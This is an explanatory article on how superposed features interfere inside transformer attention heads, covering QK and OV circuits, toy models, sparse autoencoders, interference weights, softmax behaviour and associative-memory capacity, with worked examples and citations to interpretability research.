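# Interference between superposed features in transformer attention

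## Attention heads and features that share dimensions

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token's position. Its attention layers move information between positions, and each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then copies in a weighted mix of their information.

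An attention head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the model represents far more properties of the text than that. When several properties share dimensions, a computation that reads one also picks up some of the others, an effect called interference. Inside a head, interference can distort which positions the head attends to and contaminate the content it copies from them.

### One head, step by step

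In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote attention in a form that shows its separate functions. Their description starts from the residual stream, a running vector $x_i$ of $d_{model}$ entries at each position $i$. Every layer reads from this vector through a linear projection and adds its result back. Added information stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

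A head has four learned matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, shrink a stream vector from $d_{model}$ entries to $d_{head}$, the head dimension. They produce a query for the position that does the attending, and a key and a value for each position $j$ that it might attend to:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

The head compares the query with each key by a scaled dot product, which gives the attention score:

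$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}.$$

Dot products of wide vectors tend to be large, and the division keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})}.$$

The sum includes only the current position and earlier ones, because a model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens. The weights are positive and add up to one. For example, scores of 4, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02.

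With these weights the head averages the values, and its fourth matrix, $W_O$, expands the average back to the width of the stream:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i.$$

The layer adds $h_i$ to $x_i$. All heads of a layer do this in parallel, each adding its own output.

Two operations in real models complicate this account, though neither changes the width of a head. The first is normalisation of the stream vector before each layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues fold the fixed part of this operation into the neighbouring matrices and treat the rest as a change of scale. The second, used in many models, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that the attention score reflects the distance between tokens as well as their content.

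### Where to attend and what to copy

Substituting the projections into the score and the output removes queries, keys and values from the formulas altogether:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}, \quad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K; \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \quad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

The QK circuit, $W_{QK}$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head writes once it attends there. Both are $d_{model} \times d_{model}$ matrices with rank at most $d_{head}$, so each responds to at most $d_{head}$ independent directions of the residual stream.

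To justify studying the two circuits separately, Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention weight, then runs again with those weights frozen. In the second run, each head is a linear map from the residual stream to its output, because a head's only nonlinearity is in how it computes the weights.

The split between the QK and OV circuits can cause errors in skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the present token is B, predict C". Suppose one head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the probability of "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit's output for "keep" doesn't depend on which token is attending, so the head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues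 often found such errors in small trained models.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in its activations: "is written in French", say, or "mentions a dog". If feature $a$ has the direction $u_a$ and the strength $f_a$, the stream vector at a position is approximately a weighted sum,

$$x \approx \sum_a f_a\, u_a.$$

Features are sparse when most of the strengths are zero at any one position, as one would expect of properties like these, since most sentences mention no dog. The simplest way to read a feature is to take the dot product of $x$ with its direction. For directions of length one,

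$$u_a^\top x \approx f_a + \sum_{b \ne a} (u_a^\top u_b)\, f_b.$$

The sum on the right is the interference. It is zero if all directions are at right angles, but a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ such directions. A model that represents more features than that must use overlapping directions for some of them, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), also requires that some decoder can read the features back to a stated accuracy. Overlap alone might mean that the information is lost.

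*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its present form by training a very small network to compress a list of feature strengths $f$ into fewer dimensions and recover them as $\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. With two dimensions and five features of unequal importance that were usually active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were equally important and each was active only 5 per cent of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a regular pentagon. Each extra feature lowers the error on inputs where it occurs, but its overlap with other features raises the error on inputs where they occur. Sparsity lets the network keep more features because it makes errors from overlap rare,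 and the ReLU, helped by a negative bias $b$, removes much of the error that remains.

Shi and colleagues work out a case that shows how much that nonlinearity matters. Two features share a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down, and each is active with probability $p$. A ReLU decoder errs only when both are active at once. At $p = 0.05$ it recovers about 95 per cent of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder recovers 50 per cent, however sparse the features are.

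A head contains no such ReLU. Queries, keys and values are linear in the residual stream, and the softmax acts only after the contributions of all features have been added into a single score for each query-key pair. The value path has no nonlinearity of its own. Much of what lets the toy model superpose features with little loss is therefore missing inside a head, so the softmax or later layers have to filter out the interference.

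### Why attention is a tight place

Elhage and colleagues put the usual ratio of $d_{head}$ to $d_{model}$ between about 1/10 and 1/100. The ratio is 1/12 in GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use. Its configuration, printed in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), has a stream of 768 dimensions and twelve layers of twelve heads, each 64 wide. The ratio can be smaller in newer models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both of these open-weight models have a stream of 2,880 dimensions and 64 query heads per layer, each 64 wide, which gives a ratio of 1/45. The query heads also share keys and values in groups of eight, a common way of saving memory. The heads in a layer therefore read each earlier position through a total of 8 × 64 = 512 key entries and 512 value entries.

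Projection into such a small space can create overlap between features that were well separated in the stream. For example, suppose a three-dimensional stream holds three orthogonal features, and a head has only two dimensions. The head's key matrix might map the features to unit vectors 120 degrees apart, the widest spacing possible for three directions in a plane. The dot product of any two then changes from 0 to −1/2. If all three features are equally active, their contributions cancel, and the key is the same as if none were present.

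At realistic sizes, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in 2,880 dimensions and about 0.125 in 64 dimensions. Arranging the directions carefully hardly helps when there are many features. If a 64-dimensional head took in 2,880 features at equal strength, their root-mean-square overlap would be at least 0.124, according to the Welch bound, a classical limit on how well directions can spread out. If twenty other features were active at full strength and their overlaps had random signs, together they would disturb the reading of one feature by about 0.55, against a true signal of 1.

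A head does not need to read every feature in the stream. A key matrix of rank 64 sends 2,816 of the 2,880 stream dimensions to zero, and a feature that lies wholly within those dimensions cannot disturb the keys. In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues saw narrow heads as an advantage, because heads that use separate small subspaces can easily avoid disturbing one another. Training may also separate the features that a head uses from the others. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, added a head to the toy model of superposition, with twenty features in ten dimensions, and trained it to respond to one pair of features. Those two became orthogonal to the other eighteen, which moved into the remaining eight dimensions. However, this head was as wide as the stream, so the experiment does not show what happens with the narrower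 heads in language models.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained single attention heads of width 8 or 16 on a 32-dimensional stream. The heads had to match two hidden variables to find the right position. When the components of both variables fitted within $d_{head}$, each component had its own channel. When they did not fit, components of the two variables interacted in the attention score. Most of the heads still reached 99 per cent accuracy, so overlap inside a head need not cause errors, at least with sixteen positions to choose from.

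Long texts offer many more chances for a wrong match, and head width does seem to matter there. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained language models with the same number of attention parameters, divided among either many narrow heads or a few wide ones. They tested the models on RULER, a benchmark made up largely of finding information in long contexts, at lengths from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens. Widening the heads from 128 to 512 raised the average score from 31 to 41 in models with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 36 to 51 in models with 3 billion. In the smaller model, widening only the queries and keys raised the score to 38, while widening only the values left it at 31.

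Tokui and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with a bottleneck in the query-key space, but the evidence is only suggestive. Scores varied by several points between the three training runs of each small model, each large model had a single run, and nobody measured overlap between features. Wider heads still helped when they froze all the attention matrices during the long-context stage of training, so other parts of the network must have adapted better around wide heads. Less interference could explain that finding, but so could other factors.

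### Finding the features of a trained model

In a toy model the experimenter chooses the features. In a language model nobody knows them beforehand, and the usual tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network trained on recorded activations of the first. It rebuilds each activation $x$ from a few entries of a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

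The vector $z$ has many more entries than $x$, and the function $\sigma$ (a ReLU or a variant) sets most of the entries of $z$ to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a candidate feature direction, and the matching entry of $z$ is its strength. Training minimises the reconstruction error and either penalises or directly limits the number of nonzero entries in $z$. The activation $x$ may come from the residual stream or from inside an attention layer.

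L0 and reconstruction error describe the result. L0 is the average number of entries of $z$ that are active at once, and a lower L0 means a sparser description. Reconstruction error is the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat x$, which researchers often restate as the share of variance that the SAE explains. More active entries make a closer fit easier, so a fair comparison holds one of the two measures fixed.

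Good values on both measures do not show that the dictionary contains the model's real features. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data, with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 directions had a close match in the learned dictionary. Another design recovered nearly all of the directions on the same kind of data.

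### Three separate questions

Interference can change attention scores because a query feature and a key feature that the head isn't supposed to match can still have a nonzero product under $W_{QK}$. A position then gains or loses attention as a result. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) treats the query-key space as a channel with limited capacity and argues that dividing relations among several heads reduces the interference.

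Interference can also enter through copied values, because a head that attends to exactly the right position still copies whatever else that position's value vector contains. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) isolates this problem in a single head whose keys contain only random tags. The attention scores therefore cannot separate relevant items from irrelevant ones, so the unwanted content can be removed only in the value path.

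The head may also not be the right unit to study. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan proposed attention superposition, the hypothesis that a layer has more attention features than heads, with each feature spread over several heads. An attention feature is a single operation that attends from one position to another and moves particular information between them. Features could be spread this way even if no two directions overlapped within any single head, so evidence about overlap in query, key and value spaces does not settle whether attention superposition occurs.

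## How overlap produces spurious scores and mixed outputs

An attention score compares two whole residual stream vectors, each of which is a sum of features. Multiplying out these sums gives one term for each pairing of a feature at the attending position with a feature at the other position, and the score is the total of these terms. Only a few of the pairings make the head useful, but the others also contribute because feature directions overlap.

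### The score as a sum over feature pairs

Write $f_{ia}$ for the strength of feature $a$ at position $i$. Substituting $x_i = \sum_a f_{ia} u_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b f_{jb} u_b$ into the formula for the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{head}}} \sum_a \sum_b f_{ia}\, f_{jb}\, M_{ab}, \qquad M_{ab} = u_a^\top W_{QK}\, u_b.$$

$M_{ab}$ measures how much feature $a$ in the query raises the score of a key containing feature $b$. It stays the same for every text, while the features' strengths change. Researchers call it a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it as a parameter, but it can be calculated from the head's matrices and the two feature directions. With twenty active features at each position, the score is a sum of 400 terms, one for each pair of features.

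The expansion is exact if the features add up to each whole vector. Features from a sparse autoencoder leave out a constant and an error term. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) includes both when it uses the expansion to explain attention in a trained language model.

Let $S$ be the set of pairs that the head should match. The score then splits into two sums:

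$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{head}}} \Big[ \sum_{(a,b) \in S} f_{ia} f_{jb} M_{ab} \; + \sum_{(a,b) \notin S} f_{ia} f_{jb} M_{ab} \Big].$$

The terms in the second sum are cross terms, and a score they raise or lower is a spurious score. For example, an induction head continues repeated text. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes its ideal QK circuit roughly as attending from the current token X to a position whose preceding token was X. The pair "Paris" and "the previous token was Paris" therefore belongs to $S$. Any weight between "Paris" and "the previous token was Tuesday" produces a cross term, because that pair is not in $S$.

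### Why a cross term is a product of two overlaps

Olah worked out where these unwanted weights come from in a short note on "weight superposition", part of the May 2023 update from Anthropic. He starts from an ideal set of weights $w^*_{cd}$ between features that each have a dimension to themselves. When the features move into a smaller space, each ideal weight has to move with them. It becomes a matrix $u_c u_d^\top$, the tensor product of the two directions, which responds to $u_c$ on one side and $u_d$ on the other. Applied to a head, the rule is

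$$W_{QK} \approx \sum_{(c,d) \in S} w^*_{cd}\, u_c u_d^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M_{ab} \approx \sum_{(c,d) \in S} w^*_{cd}\, (u_a^\top u_c)(u_d^\top u_b).$$

A stored relation between $c$ and $d$ thus adds a spurious term to the attention score for the pair $(a, b)$. This term is proportional to the product of two overlaps, that of $a$ with $c$ in the query and that of $b$ with $d$ in the key. If either overlap is zero, the relation contributes nothing to that pair's score.

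Two negative overlaps have a positive product, so stored weights can also reinforce one another. Olah pointed out this possibility of constructive interference in 2023. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives an extreme case, in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension and the network must double each of them. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but the tensor-product rule adds $2 \times 1 \times 1$ and $2 \times (-1) \times (-1)$ to get 4. Superposed weights may therefore combine more like a maximum than a sum in some cases. The rule explains how interference arises and roughly how large it is, but it doesn't give the exact weights that training will produce.

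### How large the cross terms are

Suppose the feature directions are random in $d$ dimensions, so that two of them typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. If the query contains exactly the feature $c$ from a stored relation but the key contains an unrelated feature, one overlap is 1 and the other is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the cross term is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ relative to a true match. If neither feature belongs to the relation, both overlaps are about $1/\sqrt{d}$ and the cross term is of order $1/d$. In 64 dimensions, the two cross terms are about 0.125 and 0.016.

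Inside a head, interference depends on the head dimension, $d_{head}$. In a construction from *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, each item that a query might look for has a random key of $d_{head}$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. The query is an exact copy of the key it should find. Its dot product with that key is $d_{head}$, while its dot products with the other keys are of order $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, so the ratio of spurious to correct scores is again of order $1/\sqrt{d_{head}}$.

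Terms of order $1/d$ are small individually, but they accumulate because every stored relation adds one such term to the virtual weight of every unrelated pair. If a 64-dimensional head stores 64 relations of equal strength, 64 terms of size 1/64 with random signs typically add up to about 0.125, the same size as the term from a relation that matches the pair exactly on one side. If five features are active at each position, they form 25 unrelated pairs, which together typically shift the score by about 0.6, compared with 1 for a true match.

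Some evidence supports treating feature directions as random. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured overlaps between the vectors that language models use to score output tokens. Across four families of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to one over the width of the residual stream, as it does for random directions. They did not measure features inside attention heads.

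Training can also arrange features so that they overlap in ways random directions would not. When features tend to occur together, their interference can add to the signal instead of disturbing it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports such arrangements in autoencoders with few dimensions or a training penalty on large weights. Features that never occur together can overlap heavily without interfering, because they are never active at the same time. In one toy model of Olah and colleagues, only one of two groups of features was active at a time, and the weights between the groups varied more than those within them. Such overlap is less safe in attention, because the query and key come from different positions, so two features that never share a token can still form a pair.

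### Five features in a two-dimensional head

For example, a head with $d_{head} = 2$ might have five features whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The head should match each feature with itself, so that a query about dogs attends to mentions of dogs.

With equal ideal weights, the tensor-product rule adds five matrices $u_c u_c^\top$, and their sum is 2.5 times the identity matrix. A feature paired with itself therefore has a virtual weight of 2.5. For two neighbouring corners, the five stored relations contribute 0.31, 0.31, −0.25, 0.65 and −0.25, or about 0.77 in total. The ratio of 0.77 to 2.5 is 0.31, the cosine of the 72-degree angle between the corners, so the head only compares directions in the plane. If the weights are scaled so that a true match scores 6, any pair scores $6 f_{ia} f_{jb} \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the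 two features.

For a query that contains one feature at strength 1, the scores are:

| Features at the other position | Score |
|---|---|
| The matching feature | 6.00 |
| One neighbour | 1.85 |
| One far corner | −4.85 |
| Both neighbours | 3.71 |
| One neighbour at triple strength | 5.56 |
| The matching feature and one far corner | 1.15 |
| The matching feature and both far corners | −3.71 |

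A single neighbour at normal strength scores less than a third as much as a true match. Two neighbours together score more than half as much, and one neighbour at 3.24 times normal strength would equal the match. Interference can also hide a real match. A position that holds the right feature along with the features at both far corners scores below 0, which is the score of a position that holds nothing.

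Changing the query would not fix these errors, because a position with both neighbours has the same key as one with a weak true match. The key vectors of the two neighbours add up to a vector that points exactly along the matching feature, with 0.62 times its length. The attention each position receives then depends on the softmax.

### The same overlap in copied values

The content that a head copies has a similar expansion. If a later layer reads feature $t$ from the head's output $h_i$ by a dot product, it gets

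$$u_t^\top h_i = \sum_j A_{ij} \sum_b f_{jb}\, N_{tb}, \qquad N_{tb} = u_t^\top W_{OV}\, u_b.$$

The number $N_{tb}$ is the virtual weight from feature $b$ at the source to feature $t$ in the output. Suppose the five features form the same pentagon in the value space, and the head should copy each one unchanged. If the head gives all its attention to a position that contains only a neighbour of $t$, the reading of $t$ is 0.31 when it should be 0. If the position contains both $t$ and that neighbour, the reading is 1.31 instead of 1. If it contains $t$ and a feature at a non-adjacent corner, the reading is 0.19.

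Better attention to that position does not separate the two features, because the attention weight $A_{ij}$ multiplies the whole value vector. At a weight of 0.5, the contribution from $t$ falls to 0.5 and the contribution from its neighbour falls to 0.155, so their ratio stays the same.

A later layer can read one copied feature and ignore the rest if their directions stay at right angles. When the directions overlap, a simple linear reader can't read one feature without also picking up some of the others.

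The two kinds of interference also depend on each other. A spurious score changes the head's output only if the positions that gain and lose attention contribute different content. In *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) derived the effect of removing a single query-key virtual weight. The output changes in proportion to the difference between what the affected position contributes and the attention-weighted average over all positions.

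### Interference weights

It is obvious which pairs the head should match in the pentagon example, but in a trained model researchers have to work out which virtual weights are useful and which are by-products of overlap. Olah and colleagues call these by-products interference weights. They studied them in a toy model and presented all their results as preliminary and low-confidence.

The virtual weights $U = W^\top W$ connect the inputs and outputs of the network from *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network has to return each feature unchanged, so its ideal weights form an identity matrix, with one useful weight from each feature to itself and none between different features. With 100 features, each active 2 per cent of the time, and 20 dimensions, $U$ has 10,000 entries but only 100 are useful. The other 9,900 can't all be zero, because the network has only 20 dimensions for 100 features.

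The note considers two definitions of interference. Under one of them, interference is the difference between the observed weights and ideal weights:

$$U_{observed} = U_{ideal} + U_{interference}.$$

The ideal weights are those the model would learn if it could train every connection between features without compression. Interference can be estimated as the difference between the actual weights and these ideal ones, so a single weight can be partly real and partly interference. However, the uncompressed model might also learn connections that the compressed model did not learn at all, and the difference would include those as well as interference.

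Under the other definition, a virtual weight is real if setting it alone to zero raises the loss, the error that training minimises. If the loss stays the same or falls, the weight is interference. This test classifies each weight as entirely real or entirely interference.

Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply. Olah and colleagues mention dictionaries with tens of millions of features, which would have at least 100 trillion pairs. One definition requires training a weight for every pair, and the other requires testing each of those weights separately.

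Comparing two training runs gives further evidence that real weights and interference weights are distinct. The researchers trained a second toy model with a different random seed, which changed both its starting weights and its sample of data, and plotted the two models' virtual weights against each other. Weights that mattered for the loss were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights were unrelated. When training continued to convergence, the real weights agreed perfectly. The interference weights became more structured but still differed between the models. This is expected if the task determines the real weights and the interference depends on how each run happened to pack its features together.

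### Why discarding small weights fails

A simple size cut-off can't always separate interference weights from real ones. It looks possible in the identity task, because the useful weights there all have the same ideal value of 1. But Olah and colleagues had already found a feature in a small language model whose real and interference weights overlapped in size. That feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text.

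The toy model reproduced the problem when given a more varied task, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. The matrix $A$ has eight blocks along its diagonal. About a tenth of the entries within the blocks are nonzero, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes roughly 200 real connections out of 16,384 possible. Some real connections are so weak that interference weights can be larger, so a cut-off high enough to remove the interference would remove those connections too.

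Other low-compute tests use how often two features are active together, or a weight's average effect. Testing each weight separately is also limited because weights can interact. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) accounts for this in a replication of the 128-feature model. Its method learns a ranking of the weights, keeps the top ones and sets the rest to zero all at once. It separated real weights from interference weights much better than the low-compute tests of Olah and colleagues. Removing some of the interference also lowered the toy model's loss.

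Turner and colleagues looked for the same effect in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code. Their model has one layer with four heads, each 64 wide, and a stream of 256 dimensions. Its 2.9 million parameters expand into 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. One of these weights is clearly harmful. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to a possible next token raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That connection bypasses attention, but the virtual weights also include query-key and value-output connections. The query-key weights generally had smaller effects, with a similar mix of useful and harmful ones.

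Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. Removing weights by this ranking worked far better than removing them by size. The remaining 30 per cent still came to about 100 million weights, far more than the original model has parameters. The harmful weights also can't simply be deleted from the transformer itself, because each virtual weight is a product of shared matrices, and changing those matrices to remove one would alter others.

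Another approach splits the parameters into separate mechanisms without finding features first. It has recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some with superposed features. Shi and colleagues point out that no one has yet tested whether it can separate useful connections from interference in a model where the amount of interference is known. The method also assumes that mechanisms add together in the weights, an assumption that fails in the doubling example.

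### Whether interference weights can be ignored for safety

Olah and colleagues ask whether safety researchers need to study interference weights at all. One hypothesis is that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. If so, anyone defending against such inputs would need to understand the interference. For alignment, which concerns what a model has learned to pursue, the researchers think the real weights probably matter most, but they are "not fully convinced" that the interference weights can be ignored. The answer may determine whether anyone can understand a model in general from its weights, instead of explaining its behaviour on one input at a time.

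Measurements on the tiny language model give some support to the view that interference matters less. In a random sample of its virtual weights, the total harm from harmful weights was about a thirteenth of the total benefit from helpful ones, and the weights with the largest effects were helpful. But these measurements used ordinary training text. If two features never appear together in that text, the weight between them has no measured effect, however large it is. In an unusual document, one feature could appear in a query and the other in a key, and the weight would then change where the head attends.

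## What the softmax suppresses and what it lets through

A spurious score affects a head's output only through the softmax. When two positions $j$ and $l$ compete for the same query, the softmax's denominator cancels out of the ratio of their weights:

$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{il}} = \exp(s_{ij} - s_{il}).$$

Softmax weights depend only on differences between scores. A position whose score is 1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times as much attention, and one whose score is 5 higher gets 148 times as much. If a true match leads by several points, it leaves little attention for positions whose scores come only from weak cross terms.

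Interference cancels completely when a cross term adds the same amount to every score, because this multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor and leaves the weights unchanged. In a French document, for example, every key may contain the feature "is written in French". Its overlap with features in the query then shifts all the scores equally, however large the overlap is. The cancellation is exact only if the feature is equally strong at every position, so an English quotation in the document could still gain or lose attention.

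### The pentagon example after the softmax

The two-dimensional head with five features gave a score of 6 to a true match, 1.85 to a neighbouring feature and 0 to an empty position. With one position of each kind, the softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.98, 0.016 and 0.002. Dividing each score by the total of all three instead would give the neighbour a weight of 0.24.

This protection weakens when many positions interfere or when one interferes strongly. The table gives the attention weight on the match when the context also contains one empty position and the positions listed. The last column gives that weight if the head doubles all its scores, which squares every ratio between weights.

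| Interfering positions | Weight on the match | With all scores doubled |
|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| 100 neighbours | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| One neighbour at triple strength | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| One neighbour at four times normal strength | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Doubling the scores helps as long as the match has the highest one. In the last row, the neighbour scores 7.42, more than the match, so doubling makes the error worse.

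The weights also sum to one when the context contains nothing relevant. With no match present, a single neighbour receives 0.86 of the attention if there is one empty position and 0.06 if there are 100. Doubling the scores raises the first figure to 0.98. Many trained heads have an attention sink, often the first token, that absorbs attention when nothing matches.

### How high a match must score

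The pentagon has only a few possible scores. In a realistic head, many small cross terms add up at each position, so a Gaussian distribution is a more natural model of the noise. Suppose that a match has score $s$ and that $n$ distractors have independent scores with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The exponential of such a score averages $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, so the distractors contribute about $n e^{\sigma^2/2}$ to the denominator of the softmax. The weight on the match is then

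$$A \approx \frac{1}{1 + n\,e^{\sigma^2/2 - s}},$$

which reaches one half when

$$s \approx \ln n + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}.$$

With 1,000 distractors and $\sigma = 1$, the match needs a score of about 7.4 to receive half the attention weight and about 9.6 to receive 90 per cent.

The first term, $\ln n$, comes from the number of distractors and would remain even if they all scored zero. The second comes from interference, which raises some distractors' scores and lowers others. Because the softmax exponentiates scores, a raised score adds more to the denominator than an equally lowered score removes. Ten times as many distractors raise the required score by 2.3, while an increase in $\sigma$ from 1 to 3 raises it by 4.

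*Attention over noisy examples* (Alemanno, 2026) derives a weight of the same form for a model whose keys are noisy copies of hidden patterns. The formula holds while $\sigma$ stays below roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, which is 3.7 for 1,000 distractors. Above that level, a few of the largest scores dominate the denominator, and the average no longer describes a typical case. At $\sigma = 6$, the formula requires a match to score 24.9, but the largest of 1,000 distractors typically scores about 19, and a match that scores slightly higher already holds most of the weight. If there is no match, the softmax "freezes", concentrating its weight on the highest-scoring distractor.

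The formula also fails when distractors are correlated. The 100 neighbours in the pentagon example all contain the same feature, so they all score 1.85 and their errors do not average out.

A head can't escape interference just by enlarging its weights, because this raises the noise along with the signal. If the noise is a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the match's score, so that $\sigma = \rho s$, the condition becomes

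$$s \ge \ln n + \frac{\rho^2 s^2}{2}.$$

A value of $s$ that satisfies this exists only if $\ln n \le 1/(2\rho^2)$. At $\rho = 0.125$, the typical overlap of two random directions in 64 dimensions, the limit on $n$ is about $8 \times 10^{13}$ distractors. At $\rho = 0.3$ it is about 260, and at $\rho = 0.6$ it is four.

The previous section's noise estimate was about 0.6 for a 64-dimensional head with 64 stored relations and five active features at each position. Yet the specialised heads identified in language models attend sharply on familiar kinds of text, as Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. These heads must therefore receive much less noise than the random arrangement assumed in the estimate would produce. They may store fewer relations, read fewer active features or separate the important directions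 better.

### Attention as an associative memory

An associative memory stores pairs of keys and values and returns the value whose key matches a query. Researchers have used this description to work out how much the exponential contributes, by comparing ordinary attention with linear attention, which weights each value by the plain dot product of query and key. If the keys have length one and the query equals key $i$, linear attention returns

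$$v_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (k_j^\top k_i)\, v_j.$$

The sum on the right is interference, and it includes every overlap at full size. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, proved that the expected squared error is exactly $(n-1)/d_k$ for $n$ random unit-length keys and values, where $d_k$ is the width of the keys. The number of values such a memory can reproduce to a fixed accuracy therefore grows in proportion to $d_k$. If a later step only has to pick the right value from the stored set, that number grows almost as fast as $d_k^2$.

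Qiao checked both predictions in simulations with widths from 16 to 256. Capacity grew as width to the power 1.22 when the memory had to reproduce values, and to the power 1.89 when it had to identify them. The first exponent exceeds the predicted 1, probably because narrow memories fall further short of the large-width limit. At width 256, the memory reproduced about 60 values to the required accuracy.

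Exponential weighting raises the capacity enormously. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, compared the squared length of the interference with that of the correct value, for $N$ pairs of independent Gaussian keys and values. The ratio is approximately

$$\frac{N}{d_k} \;\text{ for linear attention}, \qquad \frac{N}{\exp\!\big(2(\sqrt{d_k}-1)\big)} \;\text{ for exponential weights with the usual scaling.}$$

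At width 64, interference equals the signal at 64 pairs in linear attention and at about 1.2 million pairs with exponential weights. Applying a ReLU to the dot products in linear attention would raise the number only from 64 to 128 pairs.

*Kernelized Linear Attention* (Ghriss and Chakraborty, 2026) reached similar results with different assumptions. It gave every distractor the smallest overlap that the Welch bound allows and, for the softmax, assumed that each overlap raised the distractor's score. Linear attention then retrieves a value only if there are fewer than $2d_k$ pairs, or 128 at width 64. If a true match scores 8, the softmax limit is again about 1.2 million pairs.

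These figures are much larger than the half-weight condition allows. Under the assumptions of Zhong and colleagues, a true match at width 64 scores about 8 and the noise has $\sigma = 1$, so the match gets half the attention weight when there are about 1,800 distractors. At 1.2 million pairs it gets only about 0.15 per cent. Its value still stands out because the other values point in random directions and largely cancel.

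Values in a language model do not necessarily cancel. In the pentagon example, 100 neighbours take 0.61 of the attention and all contribute the same value. If the value space has the same pentagon, a later layer reads the matching feature at 0.58 and the neighbouring feature at 0.73. Attention weights and the directions of the values both affect how much interference reaches the output.

### What exponential capacity means

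The exponential capacity of attention is best known from work on Hopfield networks, an older model of memory that recovers stored patterns from partial ones. The original network can store about 0.14 random patterns per neuron. Ramsauer and colleagues showed that one step of recall in a newer version is one application of softmax attention, with each pattern serving as both key and value. They proved that the number of patterns this version can store grows exponentially with the width of the patterns.

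Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, calculated exact thresholds for random patterns in the limit of large width $N$. With Gaussian patterns, the memory can recover a typical pattern when up to about $e^{N/2}$ are stored. The condition $\ln n \le 1/(2\rho^2)$ gives the same limit if the noise ratio is $1/\sqrt{N}$. Recovering every stored pattern is harder, because some patterns are unusually short or close to others. Lucibello and Mézard derived a guaranteed capacity of about $2^{N/4}$ for that task.

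If all patterns have the same length, larger scores raise the capacity without limit. However, the query then has to be very close to the stored pattern, which is hard to achieve when superposed features disturb the query as well as the keys.

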